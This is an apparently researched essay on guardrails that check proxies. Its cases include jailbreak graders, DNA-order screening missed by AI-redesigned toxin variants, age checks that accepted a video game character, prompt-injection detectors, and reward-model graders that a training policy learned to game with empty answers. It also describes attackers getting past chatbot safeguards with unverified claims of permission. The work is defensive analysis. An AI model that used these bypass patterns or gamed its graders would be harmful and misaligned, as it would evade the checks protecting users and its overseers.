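| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.900 |

Checking for refusal phrases tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people ranked them lower. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training, so that refusals would not affect the results. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce the least useful answers from Dolphin. The same jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

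### Graders that still disagree

StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier corrected the main faults of phrase matching, but later graders still apply different standards of harm and have the general flaws of AI judges. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested 13 open models on every combination of five benchmarks' request lists and scoring rules. ForbiddenQuestions' scoring rule rated 97% of the replies to its own requests unsafe, because it counts almost any answer as harmful. StrongREJECT's rule rated about 45% of the same replies unsafe, and JailbreakBench's rated about 12% unsafe.

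Changing the scoring rule usually affected a model's result more than changing the requests. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scoring rules and 0.099 across request lists, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this only suggestive because they tested 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one finance model moved nine places depending on the combination of scoring rule and request list.

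The graders disagreed most about replies to HarmEval, whose creators used a toxicity classifier to select requests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell think this filter favoured requests that sounded toxic over requests with clearly safe or unsafe answers, and so left more borderline replies to score.

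## DNA-order screening that compares sequences and not function

Golchin and Wetter rewrote harmful requests in neutral words and found that most models then answered them. Microsoft researchers had earlier done something similar with proteins to test the software that checks orders for custom-made DNA.

Biologists buy this DNA from manufacturers called synthesis companies. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), short pieces can arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week. A malicious or careless customer could use the same service to make a toxin or a dangerous virus. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, introduced safeguards in 2009, and the US health department followed in 2010. Companies that follow these safeguards check both the customer and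 the sequence.

DNA carries the instructions for making proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape largely determines what the protein does. The protected property is that an order does not encode a harmful protein. Software can't observe what a protein will do in a body, so it mostly measures how closely the order resembles sequences from known toxins and pathogens. One common measure is sequence identity:

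identity = positions with the same amino acid / positions compared

Two chains of ten amino acids that match in seven positions are 70% identical. The usual screening software flags a DNA order if its best match in a large database is a sequence of concern, and otherwise clears it (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond sequence similarity*).

### Why resemblance used to be good evidence

Sequence similarity was a reasonable proxy for danger as long as dangerous proteins came from nature. Evolution changes proteins in small steps, so proteins that do the same job in related organisms usually have similar sequences. Someone who wanted a natural toxin had to order its gene or a close variant, because large changes made by guesswork would almost certainly have ruined the protein. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in 10¹¹ sequences may be able to perform even a simple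 binding function.

Abel and colleagues note that the method still flags harmless genes from regulated organisms and can miss hazardous genes from unregulated ones. The method also had to change once before, when biologists began to alter the DNA spelling of genes so that cells would produce a protein more efficiently. Several spellings can encode the same amino acid, so the DNA looked unfamiliar although the protein was the same. On a Microsoft Research podcast, Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, recalls that every company then had to compare proteins as well as DNA, which many were already doing.

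Comparing proteins brought the check closer to function, but it still relied on sequence similarity. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that dangerous sequences will keep resembling entries in a reference database. AI design software weakens that assumption because it can propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences that should fold into a familiar shape. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the synthesis company Twist Bioscience and chairs the IGSC's board, says in the podcast that these tools "kind of break the link" between similarity and risk.

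### The Paraphrase Project

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a concrete case for a workshop he was preparing on AI and biosecurity. Working entirely on computers, he and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used freely available AI software to generate thousands of altered versions of one well-known toxin. Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, another large manufacturer, checked the sequences with their screening software, and nearly all of them passed. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, who develops such software, says in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that his own program caught almost none of 10,000 versions.

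Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains the name by comparing the method to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) later extended the test to 72 proteins of concern in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October. Of these proteins, 62 were toxins, most of them under export controls, and 10 came from viruses. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* puts the number of variants at 76,080, or about 1,060 per protein. The developers of four screening tools ran the variants through their software.

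Many of the variants were probably useless as proteins, and a screening tool does no harm by passing those. The team therefore used another program to predict each variant's shape, then scored the variants on how reliable the prediction seemed and how closely the shape matched the original's. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work, so they mattered most in judging the tools.

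The tools flagged nearly all the proteins in their natural form, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, but did much less well on the variants. Results differed from tool to tool. Wittmann says in the podcast that some flagged hardly any of the variants most likely to work. On the other hand, an earlier version of the paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports only that "not all" of the tools could detect variants reliably, so Wittmann and colleagues evidently found at least one that could. Ticong (2025), in *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, gives a figure of about 23% for one tool. (The article adds that another tool missed more than three quarters, which may be the same result stated the other way round.)

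### What the patches caught and missed

The software developers then patched their tools. Wittmann and colleagues reported in the earlier version of the paper that the patched tools flagged an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. For all the variants, the average was 72%, according to Ticong. Comparing that 72% with the earlier 23% would misstate the improvement, because the 23% describes one tool and the 72% is an average across tools.

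The 97% and 72% figures differ because they count different variants. The patches were meant to catch proteins that might work, and many of the remaining variants probably would not, so missing those does not reduce safety. But the team sorted the variants by computer prediction, so the 97% figure is only as reliable as those predictions. If some low-scoring variants would work, the tools miss more than 3% of the dangerous sequences.

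A patch also helps only if the companies that receive the orders install it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the patches as adopted globally, but screening is voluntary, as AIChE points out, and some manufacturers don't screen orders. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines and make DNA themselves, without placing an order.

In July 2026 most of the same team published *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a harder test in which they gave the patched tools only pieces of sequences. They used 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones to measure both missed threats and false alarms. Two of the four tools performed about as well on pieces as on whole sequences over most of the range tested. A third missed many dangerous pieces, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones. Other versions of the software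 from the developers of those last two tools did better.

The Matthews correlation coefficient combines both kinds of error in one number, from −1 when every verdict is wrong to 1 when every verdict is right. On short pieces, the tools' scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. A manufacturer that chose a tool for its record on natural sequences could therefore end up with one of the weaker tools for detecting redesigned sequences.

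Wittmann and colleagues conclude that even a determined attacker who used current design software would probably have an order flagged. The test supports this for the kind of variant it included, but they selected only variants that at least three of the four tools had already caught as whole sequences. It therefore provides little evidence about the variants that escaped the patches.

### Whether the variants would work

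Screening is wrong to accept a variant only if the variant is dangerous, and nobody had made one to find out. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Horvitz says only that the redesign preserved the proteins' structure and "potentially" their function.

Making the variants would have shown whether they work, but it could have produced toxins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, says in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that laboratory work would be an important check on the results, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a sequence into a useful quantity of working toxin takes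 expertise, equipment, time and money, and that some of the variants may be impossible to produce in quantity.

Researchers at the US standards institute NIST worked with Horvitz, Wittmann and Diggans to test the same kind of redesign on harmless stand-in proteins. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that the software could produce variants with predicted shapes close to the original, but these variants did not necessarily stay active. They concluded that current software cannot reliably redesign a given protein to evade screening and stay active. Checking the variants also took considerable time, skill and money.

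This result lowers the estimate of the danger, but it doesn't change the *Science* study's finding that the screening tools passed sequences because they looked unfamiliar, regardless of what those sequences would have done. The result also makes the sorting behind the 97% figure less reliable, because a predicted shape close to the original turned out to be limited evidence that a protein works. Fewer of the variants may therefore have been dangerous than the scores implied.

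The word "reliably" also matters because an attacker might need only one variant that works, though finding it would require the costly testing that Ikonomova and colleagues describe. Harmless proteins may be easier or harder to redesign than toxins. Abel and colleagues cite several studies in which AI software produced working proteins that differed substantially from natural ones. Those studies are compatible with the laboratory result, since success with some proteins does not mean that the software can rewrite any protein a user chooses. But the laboratory result describes the software of its time. Diggans noted in 2025 that the design tools in the original project were already two years old, and would like to see such a study repeated every six months.

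How much the gap matters also depends on how many people try to exploit it. Diggans tells Michigan Public that Twist has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. That is reassuring about open attempts, but like a keyword filter's log, the count leaves out any order that raised no suspicion. Drew Endy of Stanford University warns in Ticong's article that attention to software flaws could distract from the larger threat of secret state weapons programs.

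### Screening for what a protein does

The patches made sequence comparison more flexible, but the tools still depend on some resemblance to known proteins. In their 2026 study, Wittmann and colleagues call sequence identity a "correlate" of danger and expect screening based on it to become less effective as design software improves. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2026) reports that the developers of another screening system expect theirs to become less effective for the same reason.

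The alternative is function-based screening, which Abel and colleagues define as flagging sequences whose predicted molecular properties suggest that they could contribute substantially to poisoning or disease. Predicting what an arbitrary protein does is an open research problem, but they argue that screening only needs to determine whether software can confidently rule out one particular harmful function. A small classifier for that function would return one of three results: ruled out, likely, or too uncertain to decide. Either of the last two would send the order to a human expert.

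They think this is feasible because working proteins are rare. A protein has to fold stably and fit its target precisely, and those requirements leave patterns that a model can learn even where the sequences differ. They would start with toxins, because biologists understand comparatively well how they work, and then move to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. Functions that depend more on the host, such as suppressing its immune response, would come later.

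One difficulty is the number of classifiers. Suppose a company ran 100 of them, each of which wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless orders, and suppose their errors were independent. The share of harmless orders with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Experts would then have to review almost one in ten harmless orders. Abel and colleagues raise this problem in general terms and suggest combining models that predict different properties into a single profile.

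A classifier trained to detect function could also end up detecting similarity instead. Most laboratory data on what proteins do come from natural proteins or close mutants of them. In such data, similarity predicts function well, so a classifier could score highly by learning similarity, as guard models learned vocabulary. Abel and colleagues propose test sets that would expose this. The proteins in them would come from different groups of organisms, have little similarity in sequence or structure, and include laboratory-tested artificial proteins. They also want testers to try to defeat the classifiers.

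Comparing predicted shapes instead of sequences would be an intermediate step. Wittmann and colleagues regard shape as a better proxy for function, but it is still a proxy, as the laboratory work on harmless proteins showed. Shape comparison also does not work for short pieces of DNA on their own, so a company would probably need other evidence for those, such as the customer's identity and the rest of the order. Some current tools include elements of function prediction, but Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no full function-prediction system was ready for use.

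### Repair first, publication later

At the 2023 workshop, Greg McKelvey, then a biosecurity official at the White House, held Horvitz and Wittmann's first paper and told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this," as Horvitz recalls in The Tech. Unlike Skylight, which published its finding about Cylance's antivirus program without warning the company, they followed a procedure from computer security in which a small response team keeps a new flaw confidential until a repair is available. Their team included manufacturers, software developers and biosecurity organisations, and some members played the attacker while others improved the defenses.

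Wittmann says in the podcast that the major screening platforms had a first patch within one or two weeks. Testing it on more proteins and improving it took longer, and the confidential phase lasted ten months. Around July 2024 the team told the IGSC's members about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The first public version of the paper appeared that December and omitted many details.

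Deciding what to publish took longer than the repair. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some argued that nobody can build defenses without the details, while others argued that the possible consequences were too severe to share them at all. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for other researchers to reproduce.

The published paper contains much more than the first public version, and the team placed the rest under managed access at IBBIS in three tiers: the variant sequences, the sequences with the tools' screening results, and the software. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Approved users sign an agreement before they receive anything, and rejected applicants get the reasons and can respond. The arrangement also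 allows material to be released once the risk has passed.

Alexanian says the team asked, for each item, how much publishing it would add to what a malicious person could already do. A list of variants would save such a person some work, and a list showing which ones had escaped screening would save more. Beal reasoned similarly in Microsoft's account, saying "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind" people who could repeat the experiment within hours.

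In Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity* (2025), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre argues that the patches work in the cases tested but do not solve the problem in general, and that withholding the software is further evidence of how weak this kind of approach is. He is right that the patches are not a general solution, and the team says so too. But the need for secrecy is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a list of any imperfect filter's misses would help an attacker, even if the filter misses very little.

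Secrecy is a clearer obstacle for outsiders who doubt the results, because they must apply to IBBIS to check the 97% figure against the original data. IBBIS employs Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, and the project's leaders endowed the access program, although AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party. Applicants' right to be given reasons for a refusal reduces this problem. A review committee with no ties to the authors would reduce it further.

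## Age checks that accept a video game character

Redesigned toxins passed DNA screening because they did not look like known toxins. In July 2025, some age checks failed in the opposite way, accepting a video game character because it looked like an adult.

A check based on a face has to establish three things before it can show that an account's user is old enough:

- The face looks adult.
- A live person is in front of the camera.
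- That person is the account's user.

Facial age estimation is based on how old a face looks. According to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, a program converts an image of the face into numbers and compares these with patterns from faces of known age. It then estimates an age or age range, but does not identify the person.

Liveness detection is meant to confirm that a live person is on camera, not a photograph, recorded video or other imitation. Some versions ask the user to open their mouth or turn their head, then check that the face on camera does so. The protected property is the presence of a live person, and the surface feature is a face that moves on request.

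Neither method establishes who will use the account afterwards. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, notes in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that a parent or older sibling may complete the check for a child, or a child may share an adult's account. Most of the services Ofcom studied do not routinely repeat the check, and Ofcom suggests they consider doing so after events such as a new login. But a second age estimate would only show that an adult-looking face was present again, not that it was the same face.

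Comparing the two faces would require a record of the first, which many services avoid keeping. According to the *Age Assurance Update FAQ* from Discord, a messaging platform, its face scan runs on the user's own device and the company receives only an age group. Discord therefore has no image to compare or leak. Ofcom's report mentions a breach at a contractor that may have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 Discord users, which the contractor held for reviewing age appeals.

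### The July 2025 tests

In April 2025, Discord was testing face scans to check users' ages in some regions. In *Age Verification Using Facial Scans*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that he looked forward to videos of people fooling the scans with disguises.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that allow pornography or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to keep children away from it. These duties took effect for social platforms on 25 July 2025. A day earlier, Ofcom's *Online age checks now in force* (2025) named Discord, Reddit and Bluesky among the companies that had promised age checks.

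On the day the duties took effect, a Discord user posted screenshots suggesting that the platform's check had accepted Sam Porter Bridges, the main character of the 2019 game Death Stranding. PinkNews' *Users claim Discord’s age verification test can be tricked* (2025) reports that the user tried this because their computer had no webcam. PC Gamer journalists repeated the test that day, and the check accepted the character in about thirty seconds (*Brits can get around Discord's age verification*). They found that the request to move the mouth seemed to stop a printed picture of a game character, but not a character whose expression the player could change.

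A few days later, Tom Warren of The Verge, a technology news site, reported trying the same character on three platforms in *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated*. Each platform used a different company's face check.

| Platform | Provider | Movement requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | k-ID | Open and close the mouth | Accepted |
| Reddit | Persona | Move the face around | Accepted |
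| Bluesky | Yoti | Not reported | Rejected |

The rejection on Bluesky shows that a face scan can reject the character. A single reported result gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how reliable Yoti's check is. It also doesn't show which features led the check to reject the character.

The difference may also come from how each platform set up its check. The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that such attacks typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened important safeguards. The association represents the providers, so it has an interest in blaming the settings instead of the products. Warren's results fit either explanation, since he tried each provider on only one platform.

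Gizmodo's *‘Death Stranding’ Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws* reports that Discord and Reddit did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Persona told The Verge on 31 July that it had blocked "well over 99% of these attempts" and was strengthening its systems.

Persona's statement gave neither the number of attempts nor the period. As with a keyword filter's log, the figure also leaves out any successful imitation that the company never noticed. And a blocked attempt is not necessarily a blocked person, because the user may try again. If a check passed 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

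1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Some services limit the number of attempts or impose a waiting period between them, which reduces this risk.

### Why accurate age estimates did not help

Official tests of age estimation usually report the average error:

average error = (1/N) × Σ |estimated age − true age|

The average error is calculated from photographs of people whose ages the testers know. POST gives an average error of about 2.5 years for ages 16 to 18, citing UK Home Office guidance. A game character has no true age, so it cannot be included in this calculation. A program with an average error of zero could still have accepted Sam Bridges, an adult character played by Norman Reedus. The estimate may even have been about right for the face in the picture.

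For an imitation to get through, it must pass both parts of the check:

P(imitation accepted) = P(passes liveness check) × P(looks old enough, given that it passes)

If the imitation has an adult face, the second probability is close to 1 no matter how accurate the age estimate is, so all the protection depends on the liveness check. Yoti, whose check rejected the character, reports an average error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, but that figure doesn't measure its liveness detection.

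Operators can allow for errors in age estimation by setting the threshold above the legal limit, at what is called a challenge age. The table is an invented example. It assumes that estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age and are off by 2.5 years on average.

| Estimated age needed to pass | People aged exactly 17 wrongly accepted | People aged exactly 22 sent to another check |
|---|---|---|
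| 18 | 37% | 10% |
| 21 | 10% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 83% |

Even the highest of these thresholds does nothing about a game character who looks well over 25.

### What the regulator asks for

The Act requires age checks to be "highly effective", and Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) sets out four criteria for this:

- **Technical accuracy** is how well a method determines age under laboratory conditions.
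- **Robustness** is how well it does so in actual use.
- **Reliability** means that the result is reproducible and comes from trustworthy evidence.
- **Fairness** means that the method avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes.

An age check that accepts a video game character is not robust. Ofcom lists robustness separately from accuracy, so a platform cannot meet Ofcom's standard by citing a low average error alone.

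Showing that a check is robust is harder. In a reply to an information request, Ofcom said that it does not certify or approve any provider. Its 2026 joint statement on age checks with the UK's data protection regulator does not explain exactly how to assess the criteria, according to PC Gamer. Platforms therefore rely heavily on their providers' tests and on independent certificates.

Ofcom's 2026 report covers 32 services, which it did not choose to be representative. Of the 29 that used facial age estimation, 25 told Ofcom they used liveness detection. Another two recorded a video of the user's face, which Ofcom counts as a form of liveness detection, and the last two were considering using it. Just under two thirds of the 29 had set a challenge age, most often 21. There was far less evidence on how well these safeguards worked. Ofcom found that most services had addressed obvious ways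 around their checks, but fewer could show that they had systematically tested those checks in real conditions.

The checks that accepted Sam Bridges also asked for movement, so a survey like this would presumably count them as having liveness detection. Having liveness detection therefore doesn't show that a check is robust. To judge that, a regulator would need to know how many imitations the check accepts and how many live people it rejects.

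The Australian magazine Information Age reported in July 2025 that k-ID, Persona and Yoti had all joined Australia's trial of age checks. k-ID took part only as a provider of parental consent, not of the type of check that had failed on Discord. Persona and Yoti both submitted age estimation. The trial's preliminary findings, published in June, were that there was no substantial technological obstacle to age checks in Australia. They included no hard data, so a platform could not have learned from them whether Persona's check would accept a game character.

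### Errors in everyday use

The 32 UK services completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. On average, 57.8% of the users who completed a check between July and November passed it. This pass rate does not measure accuracy, because the users who passed may include children, and those who failed include children and adults. Some of the adults who failed may have looked younger than the challenge age and then passed another check, but Ofcom could not tell how many did.

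The number of successful appeals would give some indication of how often age checks wrongly reject adults, but only six services gave Ofcom this figure, and many had no appeals process. Even complete figures would leave out adults who gave up without appealing.

Ofcom also has no reliable estimate of how many children get past the checks. In one of its surveys, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get around age checks such as face scans, photo ID or credit cards, and 5% said they had done so in the past year, though some may have been reluctant to admit it. The figures also cover every method, including borrowing an adult's card, so they do not measure how often a face check accepts an imitation. Biometric Update describes a May 2026 report that found age checks were "often seen as easy to circumvent", but that finding does not measure how often attempts succeed.

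Data on actual use are more worrying for dating services. In December 2025, around one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds spent time on dating services that had age checks to keep children out. Ofcom's sample for this age group was roughly 128 people, so one in ten is only about 13. The data do not show how they got in, and some may have used an account that an adult had verified. Dating services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness detection after discussions with Ofcom.

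Discord's check may have remained vulnerable after the 2025 episode. In February 2026, *Free Tool Says it Can Bypass Discord's Age Verification Check* (404 Media) reported a developer's claim that a computer-generated face could still pass. The claim did not include a success rate.

The UK is preparing to use age checks at a lower limit. In June 2026 the government announced that it would ban under-16s from certain social media services, and it expects the ban to take effect in spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) examines how platforms could enforce this. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* reports that Ofcom identified four suitable methods: facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID. *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many adults will have to prove their age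 too.

Much of the inconvenience will probably fall on people just over the age limit. Under the assumptions behind the table above, if a platform set a challenge age of 18 to keep out under-16s, about 63% of people aged exactly 17 would need another form of proof. Ofcom expects that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid photo ID will probably have to take action to keep or gain access.

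## What the cases share, where they differ and which repairs held

Age checks, AI graders and the other guardrails are meant to protect different properties, but each relied at least partly on something easier to measure. The table compares them.

| Guardrail | Protected property | Feature checked | Main error | Who found the gap, and how | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot word lists | The message is harmless or permitted | A listed string | Both | Anyone who reads the rule can see it | Comparing messages by meaning |
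| Antivirus program | The file is harmless | Text from a video game | Wrongful acceptance | Skylight, by taking the program apart | Detecting tampering, removing easily changed features |
| Prompt-injection detectors | The text contains no planted instructions | Words such as "ignore" | Wrongful rejection | Li and Liu, with harmless sentences containing such words | Retraining on harmless sentences |
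| Harmful-request classifiers | The request is harmless | Vocabulary and phrasing | Both | Tasawong and colleagues, from word statistics; Karne, by rewording requests | Retraining on harmful and harmless requests in several wordings |
| Response filters | The response is harmless | A refusal phrase | Wrongful acceptance | Feng and colleagues, by inserting one sentence | Switching off parts of the guard |
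| AI graders | The answer is correct | An opening line or a symbol | Wrongful acceptance | Zhao and colleagues, after a training run collapsed | Retraining on truncated answers |
| Safety test sets | The model does not help people do harm | Refusals of alarming words | Unsafe models look safe | Golchin and Wetter, by rewording requests | Neutral wording, grading how useful replies are |
| DNA-order screening | The order does not encode a harmful protein | Resemblance to known sequences | Wrongful acceptance | Microsoft researchers, by redesigning proteins with AI | More flexible sequence comparison |
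| Age checks | The user is a live adult | An adult-looking face that moves on request | Wrongful acceptance | A Discord user who had no webcam | Blocking known attempts |

Whether a check mostly makes wrongful rejections or wrongful acceptances often depends on what it demands. A check for exact matches with a reference answer mostly makes wrongful rejections, because a matching answer is correct but a correct answer can also take another form. A short set of tests mostly makes wrongful acceptances, because every correct program passes if the tests are fair, but some wrong programs pass too. Age checks that look for a moving adult face resemble the short set of tests, because almost any adult can show one, but so can a game character.

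Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of graders that whether a check errs by accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. For example, language models that grade answers usually lean towards accepting them, but one accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

### Where the gaps came from

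People wrote some of the faulty rules by hand, such as word lists and the lists of apologies that early studies used to score chatbot replies. Gaps in these rules exist from the start, and an auditor can find them by reading the rule if it is short enough. Mistakes in longer rules can go unnoticed. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of software for checking mathematics answers, in which one program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Two configurations of one program also gave different verdicts on 49.9% of a set of answers that were all equivalent to the correct one.

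Other gaps came from correlations in training data, from which models learn rules that nobody chose and that can't simply be read. Injection detectors, request classifiers and response filters have gaps of this kind. The evidence is clearest for the response filter WildGuard, whose training data included no refusals labelled harmful. For the antivirus program, the explanation is still partly speculation.

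AI graders are harder to classify, because nobody has shown that their training data paired empty answers with the label "correct". Zhao and colleagues suspect that large graders sometimes ignore the submitted answer. That would be a different fault from a learned association, and removing a correlation from the training data might not fix it.

DNA screening and age checks relied on approximations that held until technology changed. Dangerous proteins used to resemble known ones because they came from nature, and a face that opened its mouth on request used to belong to a living person. AI design software and game characters with adjustable expressions made both assumptions less reliable, although the checks stayed the same. A good result from an old test is therefore weak evidence that such a check still works.

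A grader's inputs can change in a similar way, but within months, as the models it grades improve. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a grader without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Huang and colleagues found the opposite error in hand-written checkers, which wrongly rejected a larger share of correct answers when stronger models wrote them.

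### What the accepted inputs reveal

An empty answer contains nothing correct, so a judge that accepts one cannot be responding to correctness on that input. The same judge may still do well on ordinary answers, as Qwen2.5-72B did. Similarly, the injection detector that flagged single words as attacks was not responding to whether those inputs were attacks, while a word list ignores meaning on every input.

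By contrast, the antivirus program had recognised the malware before Skylight added the game text, and the response filters had recognised the harmful replies before the refusal phrases were added. The evidence they had used was still there, but the irrelevant text outweighed it.

DNA screening worked well on natural proteins but missed many redesigned ones. Some of the redesigned proteins may be harmless, so letting one through is weaker evidence of a fault than accepting an empty answer. The liveness checks and some guard models had similar limits. The liveness checks seemed to stop a printed picture but not an adjustable character, and the guard models caught most blunt requests but far fewer indirect ones.

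The distinction affects what an operator can do before a full repair is available. If a check works within a known range, software can send anything outside that range to a person. A screening company, for example, might do this with a DNA sequence that resembles nothing in its database. Operators can't use this method when an ordinary-looking input can contain the text that misleads the check.

### Which repairs held on new examples

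The quickest repair is to block the known example. A narrow block should cause few wrongful rejections, but Cylance and the age-check company Persona published no figures on these. Such a block also doesn't reliably stop new examples. Skylight reported that its method still worked on Cylance's home edition two months after the fix, and when Lyu and colleagues blocked one empty answer during training, the model soon switched to another. Zhao and colleagues searched for phrases similar in meaning to one of their empty answers and found one that GPT-4o accepted on 16.1% of primary-school mathematics questions.

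The DNA patches did more than block particular sequences. The 2026 follow-up tested them on new fragments, with mixed results for both false positives and false negatives. It did not test them on the variants that two or more of the tools had missed.

Adding counterexamples to the training data worked best for AI graders. The repaired 7B judge still rejected empty answers it had not seen, with no apparent loss of agreement with human graders. The 32B version did slightly worse. It accepted 0.8% of the empty answers on average, and its agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa) was 0.87, versus 0.88 for the model it was built from.

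For injection detectors, the same kind of repair worked on new sentences that resembled the added ones but mostly failed on prompts from other sources. For harmful-request classifiers, Karne found that the result depended on the mixture of counterexamples. Using only one style created a new shortcut, and even the best mixture made the classifiers wrongly reject more harmless requests that contained alarming words.

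Suppressing the shortcut inside the model has had mixed results. In the five guards that label refusals, the repair by Feng and colleagues cut the share of harmful replies mislabeled as refusals because of an added phrase from 25.3% to 7.7%. The repair also worked on new positions and new data, though they did not test new wording, and the guards then wrongly rejected more harmless replies. When Li and Liu tried the standard suppression method on their injection detector, the detector missed more attacks.

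A developer can also give the check different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for its Claude models. An earlier system checked prompts and replies separately, so attackers could disguise a reply to look harmless without the prompt. The new classifier evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it.

Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, with both set to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. The weakness rate roughly halved, but the counts are small enough that chance could explain the drop. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The new classifier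 also cost about 50% more to run.

Different evidence also helped graders. Hiding the question from the judge was one example, though it does not suit every subject. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a model grader with a deterministic check, which always gives the same verdict on the same input. The grader wrongly accepted 11.5% of responses that never stated a final answer with the check, and 15.1% without it. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way. For DNA orders, the different evidence would be a prediction of what the protein does, but no complete system for predicting this is ready.

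Gupta and Joshi find that researchers have tested most repairs for graders against only one kind of error, so they can miss other kinds. In one programming study they cite, language models wrote extra tests to catch wrong programs, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### Claims of permission and verified access

A guardrail cannot judge some requests from their text alone, however accurately it interprets that text. Searching a company's network for weaknesses is ordinary work for someone the company has hired, but it may be a crime for anyone else. The guardrail is meant to check whether the user has permission, and a statement that they do is only a surface feature, since anyone can type it.

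In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026), Cisco's security research group Talos reports from attackers' own prompt logs that unverified claims of permission or ownership were often enough to make a model comply. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that its covert testers triggered the safeguards of four widely used chatbots and then got around them with common techniques.

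The value of a claim as evidence depends on who makes it:

odds of permission after the claim = odds before × P(claim | permission) / P(claim | no permission)

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 people who ask for help with a security task have permission and 100 do not. If 60% of each group claim permission, the claims come from 540 people who have it and 60 who do not. One in ten of the people making the claim lacks permission, the same share as among everyone who asked, so the claim does not help separate the two groups. A claim might be informative while only honest users think of making it, but attackers will copy it once they learn that it works.

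Suppose the company checks applicants' identity and employment instead, and 95% of those with permission pass, along with 2% of the others. The company then admits 855 people with permission and 2 without, so the share of admitted people without permission falls from 10% to about 0.2%. However, 45 people with a legitimate need fail the check.

Under verified access, an organization applies for a less restricted model, and the developer checks who the applicant is and why it needs the model before changing what its account can do. A more persuasive story in the chat then doesn't change that access. The holders of the redesigned protein sequences likewise ask researchers for their identity, affiliation and purpose.

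Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for companies that build their own AI tools, with the record of permission kept in a separate system that the conversation cannot reach. Convective, a consultancy that sells such work, also advises limiting what the model can do, for example to reading files, so that an attacker who persuades it gains little. Convective says that one model in the Talos logs asked for a written description of the authorized work. That is better than accepting a bare claim, but a user can paste any document into a chat, so someone still has to check it against an outside record.

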